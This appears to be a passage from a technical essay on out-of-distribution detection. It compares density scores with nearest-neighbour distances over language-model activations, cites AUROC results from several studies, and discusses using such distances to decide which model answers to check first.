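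Even knowing the exact density of familiar inputs doesn't guarantee the best detection. In one of their examples, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same Gaussian shifted to a mean of 2. The density of familiar inputs is the same at 2 and −2, and ranking inputs by it gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging large values instead gives 0.921, because this method uses the location of the unfamiliar inputs, which an operator normally doesn't know.

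The objection is correct about what a distance measures, but its evidence against distances comes from images. Its one language experiment used scores from a classifier's output rather than distances. Language models learn from much broader data, so they probably lose fewer distinctions. This fits Uppaal and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa became worse at separating newsgroup posts from other datasets after they trained it to classify the posts. Li and colleagues themselves accept that broad pre-training generally helps, but find that scale removes the remaining errors only slowly.

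Breadth answers their point about irrelevant directions less well. Balachandran's Macintosh posts were hard to detect by distance, even though a classifier trained on labelled examples could separate them well. More knowledge in the activations can make detection by distance harder, because it adds variation unrelated to the operator's question.

Anyone who builds a detector without unfamiliar examples has to assume something about where such inputs will lie. With nearest-neighbour distance, the assumption is that they lie away from stored activations, and an operator can test this on the cases that matter most. Li and colleagues recommend directly estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that also requires assumptions or examples. They found that adding an "anything else" class to a classifier worked only when the training examples resembled the unfamiliar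 inputs that came later.

An operator can also remove much of the irrelevant variation by comparing responses only with correct solutions to the same problem, as Mondorf and colleagues did. This requires no examples of wrong answers. Their nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 is high enough to help decide which answers to check first, but too low to decide which ones to trust.
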